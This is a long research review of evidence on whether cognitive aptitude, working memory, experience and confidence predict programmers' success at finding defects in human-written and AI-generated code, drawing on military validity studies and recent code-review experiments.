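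Both patterns are plausible in code review. A programmer who wrote the price lookup function will remember that it already takes off 10%, so they have little to work out. In an unfamiliar part of the system, the same programmer has to reason from the code, and general ability may matter much more.

### The Programmer Aptitude Test

There is also evidence about programmers themselves, and it appears very strong at first. In 1980, Schmidt, Gast-Rosenberg and Hunter pooled studies of the Programmer Aptitude Test, an IBM test of number series, figure analogies and arithmetic problems. They estimated its validity at .73 for job proficiency and .91 for success in training. If the .73 applied to code review, the test would be an excellent way to choose reviewers.

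Both figures include corrections for unreliable criteria and range restriction. If the job-proficiency studies had the same rating reliability (.60) and *U* (1.5) that Hunter used for the government program, the .73 would fall to about .58 without the range correction and to about .45 without either correction. These figures are only illustrations because the true reliability and range restriction may have been different. If employers had hired programmers by their scores on this test, some range correction would be justified for applicants, but the .58 would be the relevant figure for the ten programmers.

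The estimate for training is harder to believe. A correlation of .91 would mean that effort, teaching, earlier experience and everything else explain only 17% of the variation in training success. Even with large corrections, Salgado and Moscoso estimate the validity for training grades at .62 to .64 in jobs of medium and high complexity. Courses also tend to grade people with written tests, and the National Research Council warns that two written tests can correlate partly because they share a format.

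The underlying data also have problems. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) later acknowledged that the 1980 analysis drew on the general published and unpublished literature, so they could not correct for calculation mistakes, typing errors or differences in how much irrelevant influences had affected the performance measures. Research on the test also began when programming was a very different job. *A Review of Research on the Selection of Computer Programmers* (1961) already covered studies of the test.

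Some studies from around 1980 were too small to give reliable answers. Tuseth (1979), in *Validation of a Selection Battery for Computer Programmers*, compared several tests with supervisors' ratings of 38 programmers at a food retailer and found reasoning tests among the best predictors. With so many tests and so few people, some tests will look predictive by chance. Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, gave another programming aptitude test to 32 programmers at a tax-processing company and found that it did not significantly predict their supervisors' ratings. The test may still have had some predictive value, because a study of 32 people would miss a true correlation of .3 about three times in five.

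Reasoning tests probably predicted the performance of early programmers, perhaps better than they predict performance in most jobs. But the .73 figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate for programmers today, and it describes overall job proficiency, not defect detection.

### Do narrower abilities add anything?

Besides general mental ability, cognitive tests can measure narrower abilities, such as short-term memory, processing speed and the ability to picture and rotate shapes. An employer might hope to find one that suits code review especially well.

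Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled studies of a wider set of specific abilities than most earlier research had tested. They found that the abilities least related to general ability added substantially to the prediction of task performance, training performance and helpful behavior at work. The usual conclusion had long been that specific abilities add almost nothing once general ability is known. Nye and colleagues argue that this result was close to inevitable, because most of the earlier studies used tests of verbal and mathematical ability, which correlate so highly with general ability that they added little new information.

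In one earlier study they cite, tests that drew on visual processing, auditory processing and speed explained a further 8 to 10 percentage points of the variation in training performance. That would be a large gain. If general ability alone had a correlation of .3 with performance, adding 8 points would raise the combined correlation to about .41. But the tests also measured physical coordination, so the gain may not have come from cognitive abilities alone. Gains elsewhere have been much smaller. The National Research Council reports that in the Army's research, six tests of spatial ability added only .02 to .03 to the correlation with technical and general soldiering skill.

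It is also unclear whether matching the tested ability to the job improves prediction. Nye and colleagues describe earlier research in which different combinations of military subtests predicted performance about equally well, whatever their content. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2026) cites newer work that found larger gains from abilities that match the performance being predicted.

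Reasoning is the most obvious match for code review, but it is so close to general ability that a separate test of it may add little. A more interesting candidate is placekeeping, the ability to carry out a series of mental steps in order without skipping or repeating any. A reviewer who follows a value through several functions does something like this. Hambrick, Burgoyne and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Validity of the ASVAB for Job-Relevant Multitasking Performance*, tested students on a practice version of the military entrance test, on placekeeping and on reasoning with unfamiliar problems. The students then did arithmetic, a memory task and two monitoring tasks at the same time. Placekeeping and reasoning each improved the prediction of multitasking performance beyond the entrance test alone. That is a reason to try a placekeeping test on code reviewers, but doing four short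 tasks at once is very different from reading a pull request, and only 158 of the 270 students who completed the first session came to the last.

### A starting guess for code review

The most reasonable starting guess is a correlation of about .3 between aptitude scores and reviewers' true skill at finding defects in a test. The median correlation for the military's hands-on tests is .26, or about .31 after an approximate correction for unreliable scores. The civilian work samples give .34 with the same correction. These figures need no correction for restricted range because the ten programmers already have the job. The observed correlation with a programmer's hit rate would be somewhat lower.

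The true figure could easily be .1 or .5, since the military correlations varied that much between jobs. None of these studies involved code review, in which a reviewer has to discover whether there is a problem at all. The studies are also decades old, and rising education may have lowered the correlation since. The low correlations with production records are a reason to guess below .3 for reviewers' everyday work.

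## Do cognitive tests predict who understands code and finds defects written by people?

The starting guess of .3 comes from studies of soldiers and civilian workers doing other jobs. In about ten smaller studies that come closer to code review, programmers or students took cognitive tests and also read code, repaired it, or looked for flaws in code or related documents. In the best experiment on code review, a memory test predicted who would find delocalized defects, which involve several parts of the code, but not who would find the most defects overall. In another study, students who reasoned well understood short pieces of code better. No study has clearly shown that a reasoning test predicts who finds flaws, though a moderate effect is still possible.

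### A code review experiment with 50 developers

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment in which 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor they had never worked on. They saw 31 lines of new code in one change, and 233 and 490 in the other two. The researchers had added 19 defects to the three made by the original programmers. Reviewers had no time limit, and the whole experiment took a median of 84 minutes. On average, reviewers found 8.4 of the 22 defects, or 38%.

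Afterward, 45 of the developers took a test of working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person uses it. The test alternated letters with simple arithmetic, and after three to seven letters the developers had to recall them. They earned a point for each letter they remembered, up to 50. Working memory is a component of general mental ability, so this test covers part of what an aptitude test measures, but it leaves out most of the reasoning.

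The researchers classed six of the 22 defects as delocalized. The code below is a simplified version of part of the small change, which lets users rearrange the columns of a table. It contains one defect of each kind.

```
# File 1: stores the columns, numbered 1 to columnCount
function moveColumn(from, to):
    if from < 1 or from >= columnCount:
        return                     # no such column
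    take out the column at position "from"
    put it back in at position "to"
```

# File 2: responds to the mouse
when the user drags a column:
    moveColumn(newPosition, oldPosition)
```

The localized defect is in the line that begins with "if". The last column has the number columnCount, but the line uses ">=" where it should use ">", so the program treats that column as nonexistent and users cannot move it. A reviewer can see the mistake by reading that line carefully.

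The delocalized defect is in the last line. The function takes the old position first and the new one second, but the call passes them in the opposite order. When a user drags column 2 to position 5, the program moves column 5 to position 2. The second file looks correct by itself, so to notice the mistake, a reviewer must remember the order of the positions when reaching the call, or be suspicious enough to go back and check. The double discount is the same kind of defect, because the reviewer has to connect the new discount with one in another file.

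So there is reason to expect working memory to matter for the second defect but not for the first. But reviewers can also find the second defect by looking up every function, and many programming tools display the order of a function's inputs next to the call. The reviewers in this experiment worked in a web browser without that display, which may have made memory more important than it would be at work.

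### What predicted the number of defects found

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the relationship, which involves comparing every pair of people. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs in which the person with the better working memory found more defects, minus the share in which that person found fewer. The table compares working memory with some of the other things they measured.

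| Measure | All 22 defects | 6 delocalized defects | 16 localized defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .05 | .24 | −.01 |
| Time spent reviewing | .35 | .44 | .28 |
| Years of professional experience | .24 | .24 | .21 |
| How often the person reviews code | .20 | .31 | .13 |
| Experience with the programming language | .04 | .07 | .02 |

Tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation for the same data. If both measures followed a normal distribution, a tau of .24 would correspond to a correlation of about .37, and a tau of .05 to about .08. With a tau of .24, ranking the ten programmers by the memory test would put about 28 of the 45 pairs in the right order.

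The result for delocalized defects is statistically significant, but it comes from only 45 people and six defects. With so few people, the true tau could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. Reviewers found about 35% of the delocalized defects and 40% of the localized ones, so a difference in difficulty does not explain why memory seemed to matter only for delocalized defects.

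Baum and colleagues also built a statistical model of how many delocalized defects each person found. Remembering ten more letters was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six defects, with review time, review practice and the experimental setting held constant. Spending 40 more minutes on the reviews was associated with about the same gain, but that is a large difference in time, since the average reviewer spent only about an hour on all three changes. The researchers had a computer choose the most useful predictors using data from 45 people, which tends to make the chosen predictors look stronger than they are. The people who spent longer may also have been more motivated, so making everyone else take longer might help less.

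The size of the change mattered more than anything about the reviewer. In the small change, 76% of reviewers found the one call with swapped inputs. One of the large changes contained two defects of this type, and reviewers found them 35% of the time. Baum and colleagues found no clear sign that detection fell most among developers with lower working memory scores, as it should have if large changes overload working memory. Reviewers may have read the large changes faster or with less interest.

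The experiment may have understated the importance of memory because two things narrowed the differences between participants. Scores on the memory test clustered near the top, with a median of 45 out of 50. Of the 92 developers who completed the small review, only 50 finished all three reviews, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small one.

### Understanding short pieces of code

A reviewer who misunderstands a piece of code is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. In *Code Comprehension Confounders*, Wagner and Wyrich (2021) tested whether intelligence predicts how well people understand code. They recruited 135 computing students, most in their second year, and 117 completed every part. The students took an established eleven-part intelligence test, the closest match to a full aptitude test in any of these studies.

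In an earlier session, each student read two short Java functions, with 12 minutes for each. For five sets of inputs, the student had to write what the function should return according to its description and what it would actually return. The two answers could differ because the code might contain mistakes.

The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the comprehension score rises, on average, when the test score rises by one. The coefficients for the four parts of intelligence take account of programming experience. The coefficients can be read here roughly as correlations.

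| Part of intelligence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (logical reasoning) | .30 |
| Visual perception | .26 |
| Cognitive speed | .25 |
| Crystallized intelligence (general and word knowledge) | .19 |
| General intelligence (all parts together) | .31 |

The coefficient for crystallized intelligence was not statistically significant after Wagner and Wyrich corrected for the number of tests they ran. The paper's confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. Its other statistics imply a 95% interval of about .12 to .48 for fluid intelligence.

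The figure of .31 for general intelligence is almost the same as the starting guess for code review. The best model explained only about 12% of the variation in students' scores, using general intelligence, conscientiousness and how experienced students considered themselves compared with their classmates.

The task was also too easy. The average score was 17.3 out of 19, so students who could have followed much harder code scored about the same as those who could just manage these two functions. This usually lowers the measured correlation, so intelligence may matter more for harder code. The scores mainly separate students who made several mistakes from everyone else, so they could hardly help an employer distinguish very good professional programmers from good ones.

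On the other hand, the task was more like an intelligence test than code review is, because the students did not have to think of the inputs that would expose a mistake. In the example with the columns, a reviewer has to think of trying the last column, whereas Wagner and Wyrich could simply have asked the students what happens to it.

### Studies that found no link with intelligence

Wagner and Wyrich describe two earlier experiments with less encouraging results. Ko and Uttl tested 75 undergraduates on verbal intelligence and problem-solving, and had them debug a program in an unfamiliar programming system. Neither test appeared to be related to their success. Mindermann and Wagner asked 76 undergraduates to use cryptographic libraries (collections of ready-made code for encrypting data) with the help of examples. Fluid intelligence was unrelated to how well or how quickly they did it,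 which surprised the researchers.

If the true correlation were .3, chance could explain one of these results but probably not both. An experiment of this size would miss it about one time in four, so two would both miss it about one time in sixteen. If the true correlation were .2, each would miss it about six times in ten. The two results therefore fit a weak relationship better than the one Wagner and Wyrich found, at least for tasks in which people find their way around something unfamiliar.

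Knowledge may explain some of the inconsistency. Baum and colleagues cite a study of professional developers in which Bergersen and Gustafsson found that working memory affects programming performance through programming knowledge. Developers with better working memory tended to know more about programming, and those who knew more performed better. If so, a working memory test should predict much less among developers with equal knowledge, and an employer that has already tested its programmers' knowledge would learn little more from testing their memory.

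This is consistent with the result for delocalized defects, because the reviewers in that experiment were reading code from an unfamiliar project and had to keep its details in mind.

In *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?*, Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues asked 32 participants, all but three of them students, to fix two bugs and write two new functions each, with 30 minutes for each task. Whether the code worked was significantly related to years of programming experience, but not to any of the three aspects of attention or two aspects of memory that the researchers measured. Since most of the participants were still learning to program, a few extra years may have made a larger difference than they would among professionals.

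*The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 38 master's students looked for problems in the requirements for two video games, which are written descriptions of what each program should do. The students used a checklist, and for one game they also had a diagram. Their score depended on how many of the problems they found and how many of their reports were correct. Working memory explained 0.4% of the variation in this score, and the ability to rotate shapes mentally explained 0.2%. Neither effect was statistically significant.

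Broccia and colleagues emphasize that students with high scores on both tests found problems less accurately when they had the diagram. The evidence for this is weak. The p-value was .077, which was significant only because they set their threshold at .10 instead of the usual .05. Most students also had perfect or nearly perfect mental rotation scores, so that test could hardly distinguish between them. Broccia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sharif and colleagues on finding defects in software diagrams, where the correlations with memory and mental rotation were weak and inconsistent.

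### Noticing security flaws

Unlike the students who read short functions, reviewers looking for security flaws must spot problems that appear only when someone uses the code in a way its author did not imagine. Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, tested 70 professional developers and 39 students on such flaws. They told participants that the study was about how developers understand code, without mentioning security.

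Each participant read six short programs, four of which used a ready-made function in an unsafe way. One of the four changes the date on a server. It takes the new date as text and passes it to the operating system as part of a command, without checking that the text is a date. An attacker can type a date followed by a second command, such as one that shuts the server down. Participants had to choose the true statement from five options, and the right answer was that the program might do more than change the date.

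The participants also took short tests of reasoning, working memory and mental speed, though technical problems left usable scores for only about 90 of them. None of the tests significantly predicted how many of the four flawed programs people got right. Each extra point on the reasoning test was associated with 16% higher odds of a better result, but the 95% interval runs from 13% lower odds to 54% higher. If two developers were three points apart, the stronger reasoner's odds could be anywhere from about two-thirds to more than three and a half times the weaker one's, so the study could easily have missed an effect of reasoning. With only four flawed programs per person, luck must also have strongly influenced the scores.

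On the two programs without a security flaw, the estimate for reasoning was somewhat higher, at 31% better odds per point. The two estimates are so imprecise that the difference may well be due to chance. If it is real, reasoning may help people follow what code does more than it helps them imagine how someone could abuse it.

Brun, Lin and colleagues, in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the experiment with 129 other developers and programs in another language, Python. Short-term memory and mental speed again made no clear difference, but developers with better long-term recall did better on the flawed programs. This is plausible for this kind of flaw. For example, one program used a function that, in an old version of Python, runs whatever the user types as code. Developers cannot work this out from the program, but remembering it nearly solves the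 problem. Still, the result needs confirmation, because Brun and colleagues tested several kinds of memory and only one mattered.

A third study, *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of test, the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test seems a good match for code review, where a reviewer also has to distrust something that looks right. In the study, 37 freelance programmers took two versions of the test and worked through eight of the Python programs. Scores on the original version did not help predict who got the flawed programs right. Scores on the newer, less mathematical version came closer, but the result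 was not statistically significant (p = .077).

The test scores are doubtful. 78% of the programmers answered all three original questions correctly, compared with 17% of the people in the study that introduced the test. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some of the programmers asked an AI system for the answers. An employer who lets programmers take an aptitude test online without supervision would have the same problem.

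### Experience and personality

If aptitude tests predict defect detection poorly, an employer might choose reviewers by experience instead. In the code review experiment, experience predicted the total number of defects found better than working memory did (tau of .24 versus .05). General professional experience also mattered more than experience with the particular programming language.

Experience seems to help much less with finding security flaws. Oliveira and colleagues found no significant effect of years of programming, technical expertise or skill in Java. They also cite an earlier study of security code review in which more experienced developers were no more accurate. Brun and colleagues report that long-serving professionals made mistakes as often as relative novices, and Ivory and colleagues found that neither programming experience nor knowledge of security made a significant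 difference. Some of these results are imprecise. For example, Oliveira and colleagues' estimate for years of programming is compatible with a large benefit or a large disadvantage. But neither the three experiments nor the earlier study found a benefit, so an employer should not assume that a senior programmer will notice security flaws.

One possible reason is that programmers get more feedback on some mistakes than on others. Users who cannot move the last column will soon complain to whoever wrote the faulty column code, but a programmer who leaves a security hole may never learn about it. Ten years of work may therefore not necessarily make the next security hole easier to spot.

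Personality is an even less promising basis for choosing reviewers. In the Java study, developers who scored higher on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, noticed more of the flaws, which is plausible because finding such flaws requires imagining unusual inputs. But when the researchers repeated the experiment in Python, they found no significant effect of any personality trait. Among the students who read short functions, openness and conscientiousness each had a coefficient close to zero. Wagner and Wyrich, however, list *Does Personality Matter?*, a 2007 code review study by Da Cunha and Greathead, among several that found a link between personality and performance in software work. Since no trait predicted detection in more than one of these experiments, employers don't have a reliable trait to select for.

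### How large is the effect likely to be?

This evidence justifies lowering the starting guess for code review, but not to zero. General intelligence predicted code comprehension with a coefficient of .31, but that task was easier than code review and more like an aptitude test. The tau between working memory and finding defects of all kinds was equivalent to a correlation of about .08. A full aptitude test would probably predict better than working memory alone, because it also measures reasoning. The estimates for reasoning and security flaws are positive but uncertain, and the two experiments with undergraduates are most consistent with a weak relationship. A correlation of about .2 between aptitude scores and skill at finding a mixed set of defects seems reasonable, though these results are compatible with anything from 0 to .4.

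For delocalized defects, .3 is still a fair guess. One experiment provides direct evidence that working memory helps, and there is a good explanation of why it should. But the experiment included only six such defects, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The distinction between delocalized and simple defects matters for AI-written code because automated tests and AI reviewers may already have removed most of the simple ones.

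It is hard to say whether ability matters less among professionals than among students. The clearest positive result for reasoning comes from students, and the studies of security flaws, in which most participants were professionals, found little effect. But the tasks also differed, because nobody told the professionals what kind of problem to look for. Several of the studies with students found no effect either. The one clear result for professionals doing code review concerns working memory. No study here both gave professional developers a full aptitude test and had them review realistic changes.

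Most of these studies also provide little information about false alarms. Baum and colleagues told reviewers to report anything they suspected but counted only the real defects. Their results therefore cannot show whether reviewers with better memories were better at telling flawed code from sound code or just reported more.

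## Who catches flaws in AI-written code?

No experiment on AI-written code seems to have given its participants a validated aptitude test, but several recorded their self-rated skill, years of programming and use of AI tools. In two experiments, people who rated themselves as better programmers were better at finding flaws, but in a larger one, skill made no detectable difference. More years of programming and more practice with AI did not help in any experiment that measured them.

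### Silent defects from a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the code directly. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct, contained an obvious error that failed the automated checks, or contained a silent defect that passed them. Each participant did two rounds, with one task of each kind per round. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

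Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The fix rate also varied greatly by task. In the table, 11 or 12 people faced each defect.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 25% | 4.08 |
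| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Put members in a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Treats capitals as different again when sorting | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

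In the hardest task, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room when one ended at 10:00 and the other started at 10:00. They should have stayed separate, but the code used "<=" where it needed "<". Only one person in 12 fixed it. In the easiest task, the code showed that a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund still owed $50 instead of nothing.

All six defects lay within a single function. None of them resembled the double discount, where the reviewer has to connect two files.

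### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 attempts at a silent defect, the participant went beyond the automated checks and did some of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts show where the 43 misses occurred.

In 29 of them, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. Some reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five, the participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one. In another five, the participant produced output that showed the error but did not realize what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

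This is a reason for some caution about aptitude tests. Most of these misses happened before the participant had any evidence of the defect on the screen. Once people saw evidence, they understood it 30 times out of 35, and interpreting evidence is the part of the work most like a test item. Reasoning ability may still help someone think of trying two back-to-back classes.

Suspicion seems to have helped participants catch flaws. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then checked no more often in the second round, but more of their checks addressed a real risk in the task, and they recognized 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%. One participant had started to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain part of the gain, since every participant saw the results and there was no comparison group.

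An obvious error may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Code that people wrote, generated or had never seen

The participants in that experiment had asked the agent for the code themselves, but a reviewer often sees code that a colleague's agent produced. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared these situations in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, a study of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. An experimenter then put errors into all three, such as a minus sign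 in place of a plus or a number off by one. The first two pieces had four errors each, and the unseen one had five. Participants knew they were looking for errors, but not how many there were.

| Code | Errors found | Average time on the search | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

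Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own code, but for only 34% of those they found in code they had produced with AI. A reviewer seeing an agent's change for the first time has no such memory, so the last row is closest to code review. It is also the only row in which people marked a fair amount of correct code as wrong.

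In an analysis that Oertel and colleagues had not planned, participants who kept more of the AI's lines in their solution, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

All these hit rates are high compared with the 39% of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding-agent experiment. The errors were probably easier to find, and people who know that a short piece of code contains several errors will keep looking until they find some.

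### Self-rated programming skill

Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own Python skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The rank correlation between self-rated skill and defects fixed was .34, similar to an optimistic estimate for an aptitude test.

But with 36 people, the 95% interval runs from about .01 to .60, so skill could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Only six people were beginners, who fixed 2 of their 12 defects, and only seven were advanced programmers, who fixed 8 of their 14. Each person also faced only two silent defects, so individual scores depend heavily on luck. Six people fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed neither. We would expect nearly the same split if all 36 had been equally good at fixing them.

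In the Java experiment, participants rated their general coding skill from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with 37% less time per error found (95% interval about 23% to 49%). This measure combines speed with the number of errors found, so it does not show how many more errors the participants who rated themselves higher found. The difference could mostly reflect how fast they read. Skill in Java made no significant difference after adjusting for general coding skill.

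The largest of these experiments on judging flaws suggests the opposite. It concerned assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result has the right properties. Some researchers hope that people could review AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions with one AI-written assertion apiece and judged whether each assertion was correct.

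Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (their hit rate) and 26% of the correct ones (their false-alarm rate), so they could tell the two apart, but not well. One function returns the items that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1, but the incorrect assertion gave the expected result as two 1s. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error.

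Programming experience, Python skill and experience writing assertions all failed to predict who judged accurately. This is better evidence than a null result from 36 people, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, because a study of 86 people would miss a true correlation of .2 more than half the time.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, measured students' performance instead of asking about their skill. They gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an AI tool that suggested one line at a time and sometimes made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down where the program should count up. Students whose finished programs passed more tests accepted slightly fewer of the wrong suggestions (a correlation of −.17), but with so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.4 to .1. Even a clear correlation would have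 been hard to interpret, because accepting a wrong line and not correcting it makes the finished program worse.

Self-rated skill is a poor stand-in for an aptitude score because it also reflects knowledge, practice and self-confidence. A brilliant reasoner who took up Python last month should rate themselves a beginner. If aptitude correlated .4 with self-rated Python skill, which is a guess, and helped people fix silent defects only by making them better programmers, we could multiply .4 by .34, the correlation between self-rated skill and silent defects fixed. Aptitude would then correlate about .14 with silent defects fixed. The correlation would be higher if aptitude also helped directly, for example by helping people think of unusual cases faster.

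So these experiments are compatible with the earlier estimate of about .2 for a mixed set of defects, and they give no good reason to raise or lower it. They provide even less evidence about delocalized defects, because the Python tasks, the Java tasks and the assertions all concerned single functions.

### Years of work and practice with AI

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were no better at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. Among the programmers who judged assertions, use of AI tools made no difference either.

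The Java experiment hints slightly at the opposite. Overall, participants' self-rated proficiency with AI coding tools had no significant effect. But in an analysis of the code they had produced with the chatbot, each extra point of proficiency was associated with about 35% more time per error. This evidence is weak because the experiment had only 35 participants and the analysis was unplanned. Frequent users may have learned to get working code quickly without learning to examine it.

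Each additional year of professional programming was also associated with about 5% more time per error. This doesn't show that experience makes people worse at finding errors, because the model compares people who gave themselves the same rating for coding skill, and someone who needed ten years to reach a 4 may differ from someone who needed two. In a second model, which left out the unseen code, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. Still, years of professional experience gave these participants no visible advantage, whereas in Baum and colleagues' experiment with human-written code, experienced developers found more defects.

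Knowing about a particular kind of security flaw may matter more than seniority for catching it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a participant with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a serious error in permission rules that more senior participants had missed. The paper attributes this to security knowledge and deliberate checking habits. This is one case, and the study did not test participants' security knowledge, but it fits the earlier experiments in which long experience did not help people notice security flaws.

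People who can't program also have to judge AI-written code, or at least its results. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of data analyses that an AI model had written. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses for the best performers. In one task, the model was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half of the first ten participants noticed.

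In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu listed alternatives to each step the AI had taken. Only some participants recognized the better alternatives, and whether they did was unrelated to their professional experience or the time they spent. An aptitude test might account for this difference, but Virk and Liu did not formally assess any personal traits.

### Confidence and time as signs of a miss

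In the silent-defect experiment, reviewers often did not realize they had missed a defect, so an employer could not rely on asking them. Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met every requirement, and in 79% of the misses they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they had fixed than for defects they had missed, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Seeing their disappointing first-round results did not make their confidence a better guide.

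The programmers who judged assertions were about equally confident (around 4 out of 5) whether they were right or wrong. When the AI's comment left out part of what the assertion required, they were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with a complete one. This is worrying for code review, since coding agents usually describe their own changes.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, suggests one reason why confidence is a poor guide to who catches flaws. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of AI-written code was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

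More specific questions may work better. Before searching for errors in the Java experiment, participants rated how well they understood the code they had written or generated. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per error. In the silent-defect experiment, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings were informative mainly for comparing the same person's tasks. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run the code more often than others, so an employer can't use such ratings to choose between reviewers.

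Time spent on a task is more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of this difference must come from the work that followed finding a defect, since participants then had to fix it and test the code again. The experiment with assertions avoids this problem because participants only had to give a verdict. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds).

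The difference between 123 and 97 seconds doesn't prove that slower reading catches more errors. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. When these programmers thought an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example in which it would fail. This takes extra time, and they often did it to confirm a suspicion they already had.

Students who looked longer at each AI suggestion accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −.26). How often they pressed the tab key to accept suggestions correlated much more strongly with accepting wrong ones (.73). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong suggestions too. How often someone accepts suggestions may still be a useful measure, since a tool can record it without planting errors.

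Extra time does not necessarily mean closer reading, either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of Python code. Some sections were labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all of the code. Each section had the label for some participants but not for others.

Participants looked longer at a section when it had the label. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex section of 25 lines, and negligible for very short sections. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading, although many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. The researchers put faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so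 the experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped participants find faults. Some of that time may have gone into reading the label, which included the prompt, since 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review.

People in experiments may also check code more carefully than they do at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, while 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one respondent had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

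### Planted errors and the AI's own

Researchers chose the errors in the silent-defect and Java experiments. A change from "<" to "<=" is easy to plant and score, but AI systems may make different kinds of mistakes.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares how students handled planted errors and the AI's own errors. In a programming course, 917 students described what a program should do, and an AI model wrote it. The system showed students the program unchanged if it failed its tests, and usually planted a small error if it passed. Students more often edited the code directly when the error was planted, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the error was the AI's own, they more often rewrote their request, for example to add a condition they had left out.

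These students knew from the tests that something was wrong, so the study concerns repairing errors, not detecting them. But the difference probably matters for detection too. A planted error sits in otherwise correct code, and a careful reader can find it by checking each step. If the AI has misunderstood the request, every step may look sensible, so the reviewer has to know what the requester wanted.

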